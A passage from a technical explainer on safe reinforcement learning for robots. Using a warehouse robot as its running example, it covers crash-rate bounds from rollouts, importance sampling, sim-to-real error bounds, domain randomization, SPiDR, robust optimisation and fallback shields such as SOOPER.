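This constraint is stricter than requiring an average probability of at least 90%. Suppose the model gives 19 trips in 20 a probability of 1 and the last trip a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.95, but the average negative log probability is 0.23, more than twice the limit. The extra strictness errs on the side of safety, though it can reduce the reward.

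Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a true cost budget of 25, which they hid from the model. The average cost of the final policies was within the budget on all 12. On the eight tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, the average cost ranged from 11.3 to 24.1, and training used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task. A Lagrangian method that knew the true cost and budget exceeded the budget on three of these eight tasks. TraCeS sometimes sacrificed reward for safety, with 21% less reward than the Lagrangian method on one running task and 18% less on another.

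A simpler model, which estimated a cost for each step and a single budget, did much worse. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the model's policies averaged a cost of 284. Low and Kumar attribute this to the labels, because many combinations of costs and budget can fit them equally well.

A script produced the labels from the true cost, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when human labelers make mistakes. TraCeS assigned most of the blame to the steps around when the running total passed 25, because the label changes there. If supervisors accept trips with 24 near misses, the model learns to accept them too. The "evaluation environment" in this work only measures performance, like the test environment in the Stable-Baselines3 guide. Training took up to 10 million steps and included unsafe trajectories, so it too belongs in a simulator.

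Newer methods use other kinds of human judgement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also treats both the cost function and the threshold as unknown, but infers them from preferences. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), the user drives the agent inside a learned simulator, which produces informative trajectories without real danger.

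Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, combined comparisons with a small number of whole-trajectory labels. They trained a model to predict which of two short clips looks safer, and averaged its scores over the states of each recorded trajectory. They then trained a policy to copy the highest-scoring trajectories. They checked the selection on a further 200 trajectories, each labelled for whether it exceeded the budget. Here too, the judgements came from the benchmark's own cost function rather than from people.

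The resulting policies stayed within the budget on 12 of 15 tasks. A policy that copied only trajectories known to be within the budget did equally well, but it needed a label for every trajectory. Selecting short segments instead of whole trajectories gave safe policies on only two tasks, even with full labels. Haroon and Fleming argue that avoiding a hazard takes many steps, and that selecting short segments breaks up this behaviour.

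Safe training data do not guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories exceeded the cost budget of 20, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59. The final policy therefore needs to be tested with its own rollouts.

### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose a policy crashes with probability $p$ on each trip, independently of other trips. The chance of $N$ trips without a crash is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

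$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. After 300 clean trips, the bound is 0.99%. If the true crash rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of 300-trip tests would finish without a crash. A bound of about 3% requires 100 clean trips, and a bound of 1 crash in 10,000 trips requires about 30,000.

One crash in 300 trips raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%. To get it back to 1%, the designer would need about 475 trips with only that one crash. The designer has to fix the number of trips in advance, since one who keeps going until the bound looks low enough will underestimate the risk.

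The formula also requires independent trips. If the scripted people take the same paths every time, 300 trips provide little more evidence than one. The designer has to vary people's movements, the robot's load and its starting position as they vary in the real warehouse.

Frequent, minor harms take fewer trips to measure. If the perimeter route has 20 near misses in 1,000 trips, and the near misses are independent, the upper bound on the near-miss rate is about 0.029 per trip, well within the budget of 0.05.

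For a planner such as *Guided Safe Shooting*, these trips must be complete episodes with the planner in control. Running 100 sequences at each step compares possible next actions but does not measure how often the planner itself ends up in the unsafe zone.

### Choosing among many candidates

These bounds apply to a policy chosen before the test. Suppose the designer tests 20 routes, each of which crashes on 1% of trips, and runs each one 100 times. A given route has a clean record with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. On average about seven routes will be clean, and the chance that at least one is clean is

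$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^{20} \approx 0.9999.$$

The designer will almost certainly find a route with no crashes, although all 20 are equally dangerous.

Longer tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. With 300 trips per route, a route with a 1% crash rate has about a 5% chance of a clean record, as intended, but the chance that at least one of the 20 such routes is clean is 63%. A designer who picks a clean route and announces a crash rate below 1% is therefore relying on a result that was likely even if every route had a 1% rate.

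One correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of candidates. Each route then gets 0.25%, and the bound after 300 clean trips becomes

$$1 - 0.0025^{1/300} \approx 2\%.$$

Getting the bound back to 1% takes about 600 clean trips for each route, or 12,000 trips if the designer tests all 20 to that standard. The bound grows slowly with the number of routes. With 1,000 routes instead of 20, 300 clean trips would support a bound of about 3.3%.

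Testing the chosen route on fresh rollouts usually takes fewer trips. The designer runs each of the 20 routes 100 times, picks one, and runs it another 300 times with new random conditions, for a total of 2,300 trips instead of 12,000. The earlier trips do not count towards the bound. Because the designer chose the route before the new trips, the ordinary bound of 1% applies if all 300 are clean.

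The second test loses its value if the designer can repeat it at will, because trying another route after each failure is again choosing among many tests. If the plan allows two attempts, each should get half the error allowance, which requires about 370 clean trips per attempt. The same applies if the designer retrains a learning algorithm after each failed test.

A procedure can also test several candidates without dividing the error allowance among them, if they have a natural order. Haroon and Fleming use this method to choose how many trajectories to keep. They start with the top 15% by score, check that selection against the 200 labels, and move to larger selections until one fails. Each check uses the full 10% error allowance. The procedure can certify an unacceptable selection only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its check, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

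The warehouse designer could test the robot's top speed in the same way, starting with the slowest setting. The robot makes 300 trips at each setting. The designer stops at the first crash and uses the last setting that finished all its trips without one. The designer must fix the order of the settings before seeing any results.

The test can also fail to certify any selection. When Haroon and Fleming set a limit of 25% unsafe trajectories, it certified a selection on only four of the 15 tasks. On the other 11, their method used a conservative selection and reported it as uncertified.

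Fresh rollouts do not correct the simulator's own errors, which also make the best-scoring candidate look better than it is. Qu and colleagues prove that if a model's errors average out to zero for every plan, a planner's average overestimate of its chosen plan is at least as large as the average value lost by not choosing the best one.

### Sampling aimed at rare failures

Thirty thousand clean trips may take too long in a detailed simulator. Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. If a scenario $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in the real warehouse and $q(x)$ in the simulation, each crash counts with weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. The estimated crash rate over $N$ trips is

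$$\hat p_{\text{crash}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\, \mathbf{1}[\text{crash on trip } i],$$

where the last term is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a person steps out in front of the robot on 1 trip in 1,000, the robot hits the person in 10% of these cases, and it never crashes otherwise, so the true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. The designer makes a person step out on half of the simulated trips and gives each trip where this happens a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. A thousand simulated trips produce about 50 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 526,000 trips for the same precision.

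The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause crashes and how common they are. If people really step out on 1 trip in 100, the estimate is ten times too low. The simulation must also give every scenario that can cause a crash some chance of occurring. If the designer removes wet floors to concentrate on pedestrians, no weighting can account for the crashes they cause.

Long trajectories are also a problem because, if the simulation changes the probabilities at every step, the weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios at all its steps. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000, so one crash with that weight can dominate the estimate.

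Recent methods learn where to sample. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes the common approach of using a fast approximate model to find likely failures before running the slow simulator. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) accurately estimates failure probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000 in numerical examples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees for a finite number of samples, which a designer needs to state a bound rather than an estimate.

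The same idea can provide training data. As a policy improves, ordinary sampling finds fewer of the failures the policy still has to learn from. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict which scenarios would make a robot fail, and sampled those more often. They kept some chance of selecting every scenario and used weights to correct approximately for the change in sampling. Together with a switch between the original policy and one trained on the risky scenarios, this reduced failure rates by 59% to 67% on walking and object-handling tasks.

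The switch is there because concentrating on rare cases can weaken performance on ordinary ones. In a small classification experiment, He and colleagues compared two training sets of the same size. The set with more varied rare cases raised accuracy on unfamiliar rare cases from 45% to 77%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary cases from 92% to 71%.

Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in driving. Fewer than 14% of the recorded collisions they analysed involved pedestrians, so they added more data, including scenes in which pedestrians stepped into the car's path, and retrained the system. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 km, but the share of trips that ended with the car stuck rose from 6.6% to 11%.

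Designers can also search directly for failures. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi et al., 2026) uses a program that varies the starting conditions to find ones that make an agent crash. It then trains a second agent on the recorded successes and failures, and uses that agent to find cases where the first one earned less reward than it could have. Such a search can prove that a policy can crash, but it does not measure how often. If the robot crashes from 3 of 10 starting positions that a search picked out as dangerous, its crash rate in the warehouse could still be far below 30%.

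## Allowing for errors in the evaluation environment

Extra rollouts cannot correct a simulator that differs from the real warehouse. To rely on the simulated near-miss rate, the designer needs a bound on how far that rate can be from the real one, and a training method that keeps the robot safe for any difference within that bound.

### How small errors lead to crashes

Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the robot has a 2% chance of skidding at the next step in the simulator, the real chance is between 1.9% and 2.1%.

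To see the effect over a whole trip, imagine running the policy in both environments side by side. While the two copies are in the same state, the policy can pick the same action for both. Because the total variation is at most $\varepsilon$, it is possible to draw the two next states so that they match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The copies therefore separate at any one step with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and at some point in $T$ steps with probability at most $T\varepsilon$. A crash can occur in only one environment if the copies have separated, so

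$$\left|P_{\text{real}}(\text{crash within } T) - P_{\text{sim}}(\text{crash within } T)\right| \le T\varepsilon.$$

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the difference can be as much as 0.1, so a crash rate of 1% in simulation may be 11% in reality. Even unlimited rollouts do not reduce this difference, because the formula does not depend on the number of rollouts.

The copies never separate with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, so the difference is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$, or 9.5% in this example. This is slightly tighter than $T\varepsilon$, and the improvement matters more over 1,000 steps, where $T\varepsilon$ reaches 100% and is useless, while the tighter bound is 63%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same reasoning to improve the standard bound on how much model errors affect a policy's estimated value.

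They also construct a pair of environments that reaches their bound exactly, so no tighter bound is possible without more information. Something similar could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the simulator leaves out a fault that locks a wheel on one step in 1,000 and always causes a crash. A simulated crash rate of 1% then corresponds to a real rate of 10.4%. A fidelity test on 10,000 recorded steps would include only about ten such faults.

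### A bound on cost

Total variation does not measure how far apart two predictions are. If a simulator without randomness puts the robot at 1.000 metres and the real robot always reaches 1.001 metres, the total variation is 1, its maximum, although a millimetre rarely matters. *SPiDR*, published in September 2025 by Yarden As and colleagues, uses the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, using the shortest possible moves. In this example it is 0.001. The bound is

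$$J_c^{*}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, D_W(p_\xi, p^{*})(s,a)\right].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $J_c^{*}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted cost in the target environment.
- $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings, such as friction and mass. $J_c^{\xi}(\pi)$ is the expected cost under those settings, and $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ averages over the simulators used in training.
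- $p_\xi$ and $p^{*}$ are the next-state distributions in the simulator and the target, and $D_W(p_\xi, p^{*})(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between them after action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}$ averages over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, giving earlier steps more weight.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $L$ is the most that the expected future cost in the target can change when the state changes by one unit. It is a Lipschitz constant, like the $L$ for prediction errors earlier, but of a different function.

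An average displacement of $D_W$ at one step changes the expected future cost by at most $L \times D_W$. This can happen at every step, and the discounted sum $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and a distance of 0.001 everywhere, the second term is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.01} \times 0.001 = 0.099.$$

This is an amount of cost, not a probability. Suppose the perimeter route has a discounted cost of 0.02 in simulation and the budget is 0.05. The real cost could then be as high as 0.119, so the designer cannot certify the route. To certify it, the designer would need a distance of at most about 0.0003, or a third of a millimetre if the state is a position in metres.

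The result is just as sensitive to $L$. If a one-centimetre difference determines whether the robot clips a shelf, $L$ may be 100, and the same one-millimetre error adds 9.9 instead of 0.099. Discounting also reduces the weight of later harms, so a near miss at step 100 is weighted by only 0.37. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 corrects much of this, but makes the added term about ten times larger.

### Domain randomization

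Engineers rarely know the real friction or mass exactly. In domain randomization, they train one policy in many versions of the simulator, each with physical parameters drawn at random from chosen ranges. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) says the aim is to make the ranges broad enough to include the real world. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), the method produced policies that flew a real quadrotor in 2017 and manipulated a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand in 2019.

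These successes concern task performance more than safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot arm may still place objects accurately after transfer while exceeding its force limits. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions on the set of simulators, the policy's loss of return grows more slowly than the length of the task, but this result does not limit the cost.

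The usual safety constraint is $\mathbb{E}_\xi[J_c^\xi(\pi)] \le d$, which keeps the average cost over all simulators within the budget $d$. Suppose a robot averages 0.01 near misses per trip on each of nine dry simulated floors and 0.30 on a tenth, wet floor. The overall average is 0.039, within a budget of 0.05. But if the real floor is wet, the robot will have six times as many near misses as the budget allows.

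Apart from the averaging problem, a policy can break the budget even when every simulator is almost perfect, as an example in *SPiDR* shows. The agent chooses once between two actions, and the riskier one earns more reward. In every simulator, the riskier action leads to a permanent costly state with probability 0.501, exactly the most that the budget allows, so the agent picks it. In reality the probability is 0.502. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of 1 per step, the real cost is 49.7 and the budget is 49.6. The example proves that having simulators close to reality does not by itself guarantee that a policy stays within the budget, although an excess this small would seldom matter.

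Picking the policy with the best average score on $n$ sampled simulators also makes it look better than it is, just as picking the best of many routes does. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) shows that this bias does not grow as $n$ increases. Its algorithm estimates the remaining gap to decide when to stop training. This corrects for too few samples from the chosen ranges, but not for choosing the wrong ranges.

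Widening the ranges does not always help either. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with throttle limits of 0.4–0.6, then widened them in steps to 0.1–0.9. The policies still exceeded the cost budget in a test simulator with more realistic physics. The training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which no throttle setting can reproduce. Automatic methods adjust the ranges during training, but only for parameters that engineers have already chosen to vary, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that engineers working on four-legged robots first had to improve the model of the motors and then randomize only what remained uncertain.

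### Adding disagreement to the cost

SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", keeps the randomized simulators but makes the agent pay for entering states where their predictions differ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators in which to run the policy. For each one, draw $n$ more simulators that only make predictions.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action. The main simulator produces the next state, the reward and the cost $c(s,a)$.
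3. Give the same state and action to the other $n$ simulators, and record their predicted next states.
4. Calculate the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and add the variances together to get the disagreement $v(s,a)$.
5. Replace the cost with $\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.
6. Train the policy on these trajectories with any constrained learning algorithm, keeping the original budget.

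Suppose three simulators predict that a braking robot will be at 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02 metres. The variance is about 0.00027, so with $\lambda = 100$ this step adds a penalty of 0.027. If the robot is cruising and the predictions are 0.999, 1.000 and 1.001 metres, the penalty is only 0.00007. The agent can stay within the budget by driving more slowly so that it avoids hard braking.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The Go1 had to follow speed commands without moving any joint into the outer quarter of its range. They trained policies with five random seeds, entirely in simulation, and ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. Ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real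 machines. SPiDR met the limit on both machines. It also earned more reward on the car, because the faster policies trained with ordinary domain randomization often overshot the goal.

The team also tried RAMU, which Queeney and Benosman (2023) present in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. RAMU trains in a single simulator, randomly shifting each recorded next state several times and giving more weight to the shifts with worse consequences. On the Go1, it followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The comparison favours SPiDR, since RAMU trained without domain randomization. The team acknowledges that combining the two might work better.

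The six simulated tasks included walking, balancing and driving, and the test simulator always differed from the training ones. SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks. Domain randomization and training in a single simulator both failed on all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from a standard robotics benchmark, but only SPiDR stayed within the budget on the race car task, where the training simulators lacked tyre forces. In the three tasks where the team varied $n$, eight predicting simulators were enough to stay within the budget, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

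A simpler precaution is to train with a smaller budget. In tests with the real car, As and colleagues reduced the training budget to 7.5 and then to zero. The cost on the car fell but stayed over the limit, partly because the learning algorithm could not find a policy with zero cost. A smaller budget also adds the same caution in every state, including those that the simulator models well.

### Weak points in the guarantee

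As and colleagues prove that their approach is safe if the penalty is at least $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance between any simulator and the target. The penalised cost of every policy is then at least as high as its real cost, so a policy that meets the budget in training also meets it in reality. But both $L$ and the distance are unknown, so nobody can calculate this penalty without data from the target, and the algorithm uses $\lambda v(s,a)$ instead.

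A second theorem connects disagreement to the true distance. With high probability,

$$\max_{\xi} D_W(p_\xi, p^{*})(s,a) \le C_1 v(s,a) + C_2\,\delta + \sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}} + \frac{C_4}{n}.$$

Here $\delta$ is an upper bound on how far the real dynamics, or those of any single simulator, are from the average simulator. The values $C_1$ to $C_4$ depend on the problem and the required confidence, and grow at most slowly with $n$. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves $C_2\delta$ unchanged. We cannot determine $\delta$ from how much the simulators disagree, because simulators that share an error make the same wrong prediction.

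Suppose the real loading dock has a ramp and every simulated dock is flat. All the simulators predict that a robot parked there will stay still, but the real robot rolls backwards. Because the predictions agree, their variance is zero, which makes the penalty zero however large $\lambda$ is. The proof avoids this case by assuming that predictions always vary by some minimum amount.

The race car results show that the penalty can sometimes cover a shared error. The simulators disagreed most about situations that are sensitive to the car's settings, and tyre forces probably also mattered most in these situations, such as fast turns. In another test, on a pole balanced on a cart, the simulators disagreed most near the upright position, where a small push has a large effect. A ramp at the loading dock has no such connection with friction or mass.

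The penalty also depends on how confident the engineers are in their simulator. If they halve the range of friction values, the predictions spread about half as far and the variance falls to about a quarter. If the engineers are overconfident, the penalty will be too small unless they raise $\lambda$.

To choose $\lambda$, As and colleagues recommend first making the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. Engineers then test the real machine with the largest $\lambda$ they are considering, and lower it until the real cost is close to the budget. SPiDR's first real run can be safe, but only if the starting value is large enough. The team expects engineers to judge this from their prior knowledge of the simulator, which they cannot check by running simulations.

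### Planning for the worst case

Robust optimisation does not average over the possible environments. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics, and the algorithm looks for a policy that satisfies

$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_r^{p}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_c^{p}(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that solves this problem is safe in the real environment if that environment is in the set. In the earlier example with ten floors, the policy would have to meet the budget on the wet floor taken by itself. SPiDR's theoretical penalty also uses the largest distance at each state and action, but SPiDR still averages the penalised cost over the simulators.

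The problem amounts to a game in which an opponent picks the worst dynamics for each policy. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda (2025) train the policy and the opponent together. This is harder than ordinary training, partly because the dynamics that minimise reward may not be the ones that maximise cost. To simplify the calculation, most methods let the opponent choose the dynamics separately for each state and action. The opponent can then make the floor slippery wherever the robot brakes and sticky wherever it accelerates. Because no real floor behaves this way, the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary.

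Caution can slow a robot down, as the earlier braking example shows. The simulated stopping distance was 1.2 metres, but the real one could be 1.5. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that must always stop within 1.2 metres has to drive at $\sqrt{1.2/1.5}$, or 89%, of full speed. If the simulator was right, the robot gains nothing from driving 11% slower.

Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, measured the trade-off on five simulated tasks. Their worst-case method shifts each recorded next state in the most harmful direction, by about 2% on average, when it estimates future reward and cost. They compared it with several alternatives in test simulators with altered physics. One alternative was an adversary that took over the controls on a share of the training steps. Reward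 and cost are relative to ordinary constrained training in one simulator:

| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomization, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary on 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
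| Worst-case shifts | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary on 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The share of safe policies was 11 percentage points higher with worst-case shifts than with domain randomization over the right parameter, and reward was 7% lower. Most of the robust methods earned more reward than ordinary training because ordinary policies also perform badly when the physics changes. In the original training simulator, the worst-case policies usually earned less than the ordinary ones, so caution reduces reward most when the simulator is accurate.

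The table also shows how much domain randomization depends on knowing what will change. Varying a parameter other than the one that changed in the tests was hardly better than varying nothing. RAMU and the worst-case method did not require knowing which parameter would change, but they required choosing how large the shifts should be. A set of shifted environments that is too small leaves out the real environment, and 13% of the worst-case policies still exceeded the budget. If the set is too large, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint.

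The attitude to risk alone makes a difference. When Queeney and Benosman replaced RAMU's emphasis on bad outcomes with a plain average over the same shifts, the share of safe policies fell from 80% to 74%.

### Checking a policy against real records

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) notes that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to one finished policy in one real environment. Its method, Dejavu, checks the finished policy before it controls the real machine. Dejavu requires a safe policy already running in the target environment. Engineers record that policy's trajectories and use them to estimate the safety cost the new policy would have incurred.

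The estimate uses importance weights, as in the search for rare failures, but here they correct for a change of policy rather than a change of conditions. If $\pi$ is the current policy and $\tilde\pi$ the new one, the cost at step $t$ gets the weight

$$\rho_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

The transition probabilities cancel out because both policies would act in the same real environment. A poor simulator therefore cannot invalidate the test. It can only produce worse candidates, which need more real data to pass or never pass.

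Engineers deploy the new policy once an upper confidence bound on its cost falls below the limit. The bound holds for every sample size at once, so they can check it after each batch of trips and stop as soon as the policy passes.

Tangri and Calliess divide one error allowance among all the tests, so that it covers an unlimited series of new policies. In the simplest version, the first test gets a half of the allowance, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the whole. With a total allowance of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy then stays at or below 5%, provided that the starting policy is safe and the method's other assumptions hold.

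One of those assumptions is that the weights have a known upper limit, but weights multiplied over many steps can become very large. Dejavu caps them, but if the cap takes effect, the estimated cost can be too low. Tangri and Calliess therefore suggest training each new policy to stay close to the current one.

The current policy must also sometimes take the actions that the new one would take. If the robot never uses the short cut, its records contain no evidence about it, so Dejavu cannot validly approve a policy that relies on it. To get that evidence, the robot has to try the short cut in the real warehouse. SOOPER, the method by Wendl and colleagues, similarly tries new actions as it continues learning in the target environment.

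## Acting in the target environment with a fallback

A policy that stays within budget in the simulated warehouse can still encounter conditions on the real floor that the simulator left out. Many methods therefore keep a fallback policy ready while the learned policy is in control. The fallback helps only if it takes over while it can still prevent harm, so the main design decision is when to switch.

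### When to hand over

Before each action, the system observes the state and predicts the outcome of the action the learned policy proposes. It then allows that action or replaces it with one from the fallback policy. Researchers often call this arrangement a shield.

Checking whether the next state is forbidden is not enough. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out that a state can be outside the forbidden set and still lead to harm that is very hard to avoid. For example, a robot driving at full speed towards a shelf half a metre away has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

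A better test is whether the fallback could still bring the robot to safety after the proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a shield that predicts one step of the learned policy followed by up to $N$ steps of the fallback. The state is recoverable if the system stays within its safety limits throughout and reaches a region where the fallback can keep it indefinitely. For the warehouse robot, that region might be every state in which it is standing still, away from people.

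Suppose the robot's full speed is 2 metres per second, it chooses an action ten times a second, and its worst-case stopping distance is 1.5 metres, as before. At 1.8 metres from a shelf, one more step at full speed would leave 1.6 metres, so the shield allows it. At 1.6 metres, another step would leave only 1.4, so the fallback has to brake. A rule that waited until the distance fell below 1.5 metres would start braking at 1.4, which is too late in the worst case.

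With this test, a safety proof needs to cover only the fallback and the predictions. The learned policy can be any neural network, because the shield checks each of its actions. Proving that a simple braking rule is safe is much easier than proving that a large network is.

When outcomes are partly random, small risks add up over a trip, so *RECREG* divides the total allowed risk among the steps. If the total is 1% over 100 steps, the shield permits an action only if the chance of harm is below 0.01%, assuming the fallback takes control afterwards.

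### The switching rule in SOOPER

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, applies the same idea to a cost budget. Its fallback is a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on old data, that must meet the budget in every environment that is plausible at the start. In the simulated transfer experiments, the team trained the fallbacks with SPiDR.

The agent also learns a model of the target environment from its real trips. The model consists of several neural networks, and their disagreement $\sigma_n(s,a)$ measures how uncertain the predictions are after $n$ episodes. The agent uses the model to make a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the fallback from then on:

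$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\right], \qquad s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a.$$

The term with $\lambda$ raises the forecast wherever the networks disagree. At step $t$, the agent adds this forecast to the discounted cost it has already incurred, $C_t$:

$$\Phi_t = C_t + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t, a_t).$$

If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

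For example, let the cost be the number of seconds that the robot spends within two metres of a person, with a budget of 10 per trip and $\gamma = 0.99$. The robot makes one decision per second. After 20 seconds its discounted cost is 4, and the learned policy proposes entering the aisle. The model predicts that entering and then following the fallback would cost another 4, and the disagreement penalty adds 4 more. Since $0.99^{20}$ is about 0.82,

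$$\Phi_{20} = 4 + 0.82 \times 8 \approx 10.5,$$

and the fallback takes over. On a quieter trip, with a cost so far of only 2, the sum would be about 8.5 and the robot would enter. The records from such trips improve the model. Once the penalty has fallen from 4 to 2, the sum in the original situation is about 8.9, so the robot can enter there too.

The safety theorem states that if $\lambda$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this rule keeps the expected discounted cost within the budget in every episode, where $\delta$ is the chance that the real environment lies outside the model's plausible range. The theorem also relies on a fallback that really is safe and on several assumptions about how smoothly the environment behaves. The proof assumes that once the fallback takes over, it stays in control until the end of the episode, so an implementation should do the same.

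The theorem appears too strong when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Suppose the fallback costs nothing, the budget is 6, and a risky action leads half the time to an unavoidable cost of 10 and otherwise changes nothing. Ignoring discounting, the forecast is 5, so the rule allows the action. If nothing changes, the cost so far is still zero, and the rule allows the action again. A robot that keeps taking the action will almost certainly incur the cost eventually, so its expected cost is close to 10, which is over the budget. The proof treats the time of the switch as fixed, although that time depends on the outcome of each risky action. Limiting how much expected cost each step may add, as *RECREG* does with risk, would prevent this but make the robot more cautious.

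### Learning to do without the fallback

Between real trips, the agent trains in its learned model. When a simulated run ends because the fallback would have taken over, the agent receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from there.

Suppose one simulated route earns 3 points before triggering the fallback, which would earn at least 4 more. That route scores 7. Another route earns 9 without triggering the fallback, so training favours it. Because the early ending already accounts for safety, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training without a separate constraint.

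The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. Data from real visits to those states reduce the disagreement, which lowers the cost forecasts. The fallback then takes over less often, and the range of permitted behaviour grows. A second theorem limits the total reward the agent loses over $N$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. If the environment is not too complex to learn, this total grows more slowly than $N$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

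### SOOPER's results

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking and driving, whose physics differed from the simulator that produced the fallback. They compared it with SAILR, an earlier method that also uses a backup policy, and with two standard constrained algorithms. All the methods started from the same cautious policy. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it also roughly matched or exceeded the reward of every other method that met the limit. The team averaged each cost over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded the limit.

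The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 decisions a second, and both its controls and its position measurements were delayed. In five repetitions, SOOPER kept the cost within the limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of its simulator-trained fallback. A repeat of the test used a fallback trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and again the car improved while staying within the limit.

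The team also tested the parts of the method separately. When they removed the early endings from the simulated runs, costs remained high on two tasks because the agent got no signal in training that its behaviour would trigger the fallback. With the early endings, the fallback took over less often as training went on.

The team also compared a trained fallback with a hand-written one that braked. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than the one used in pre-training, both kept the robot safe, but the agent learned more slowly with the braking rule. A trained fallback also shows the agent roughly where to go. Agents that had to learn the task policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with a fallback.

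### A guide that protects a student

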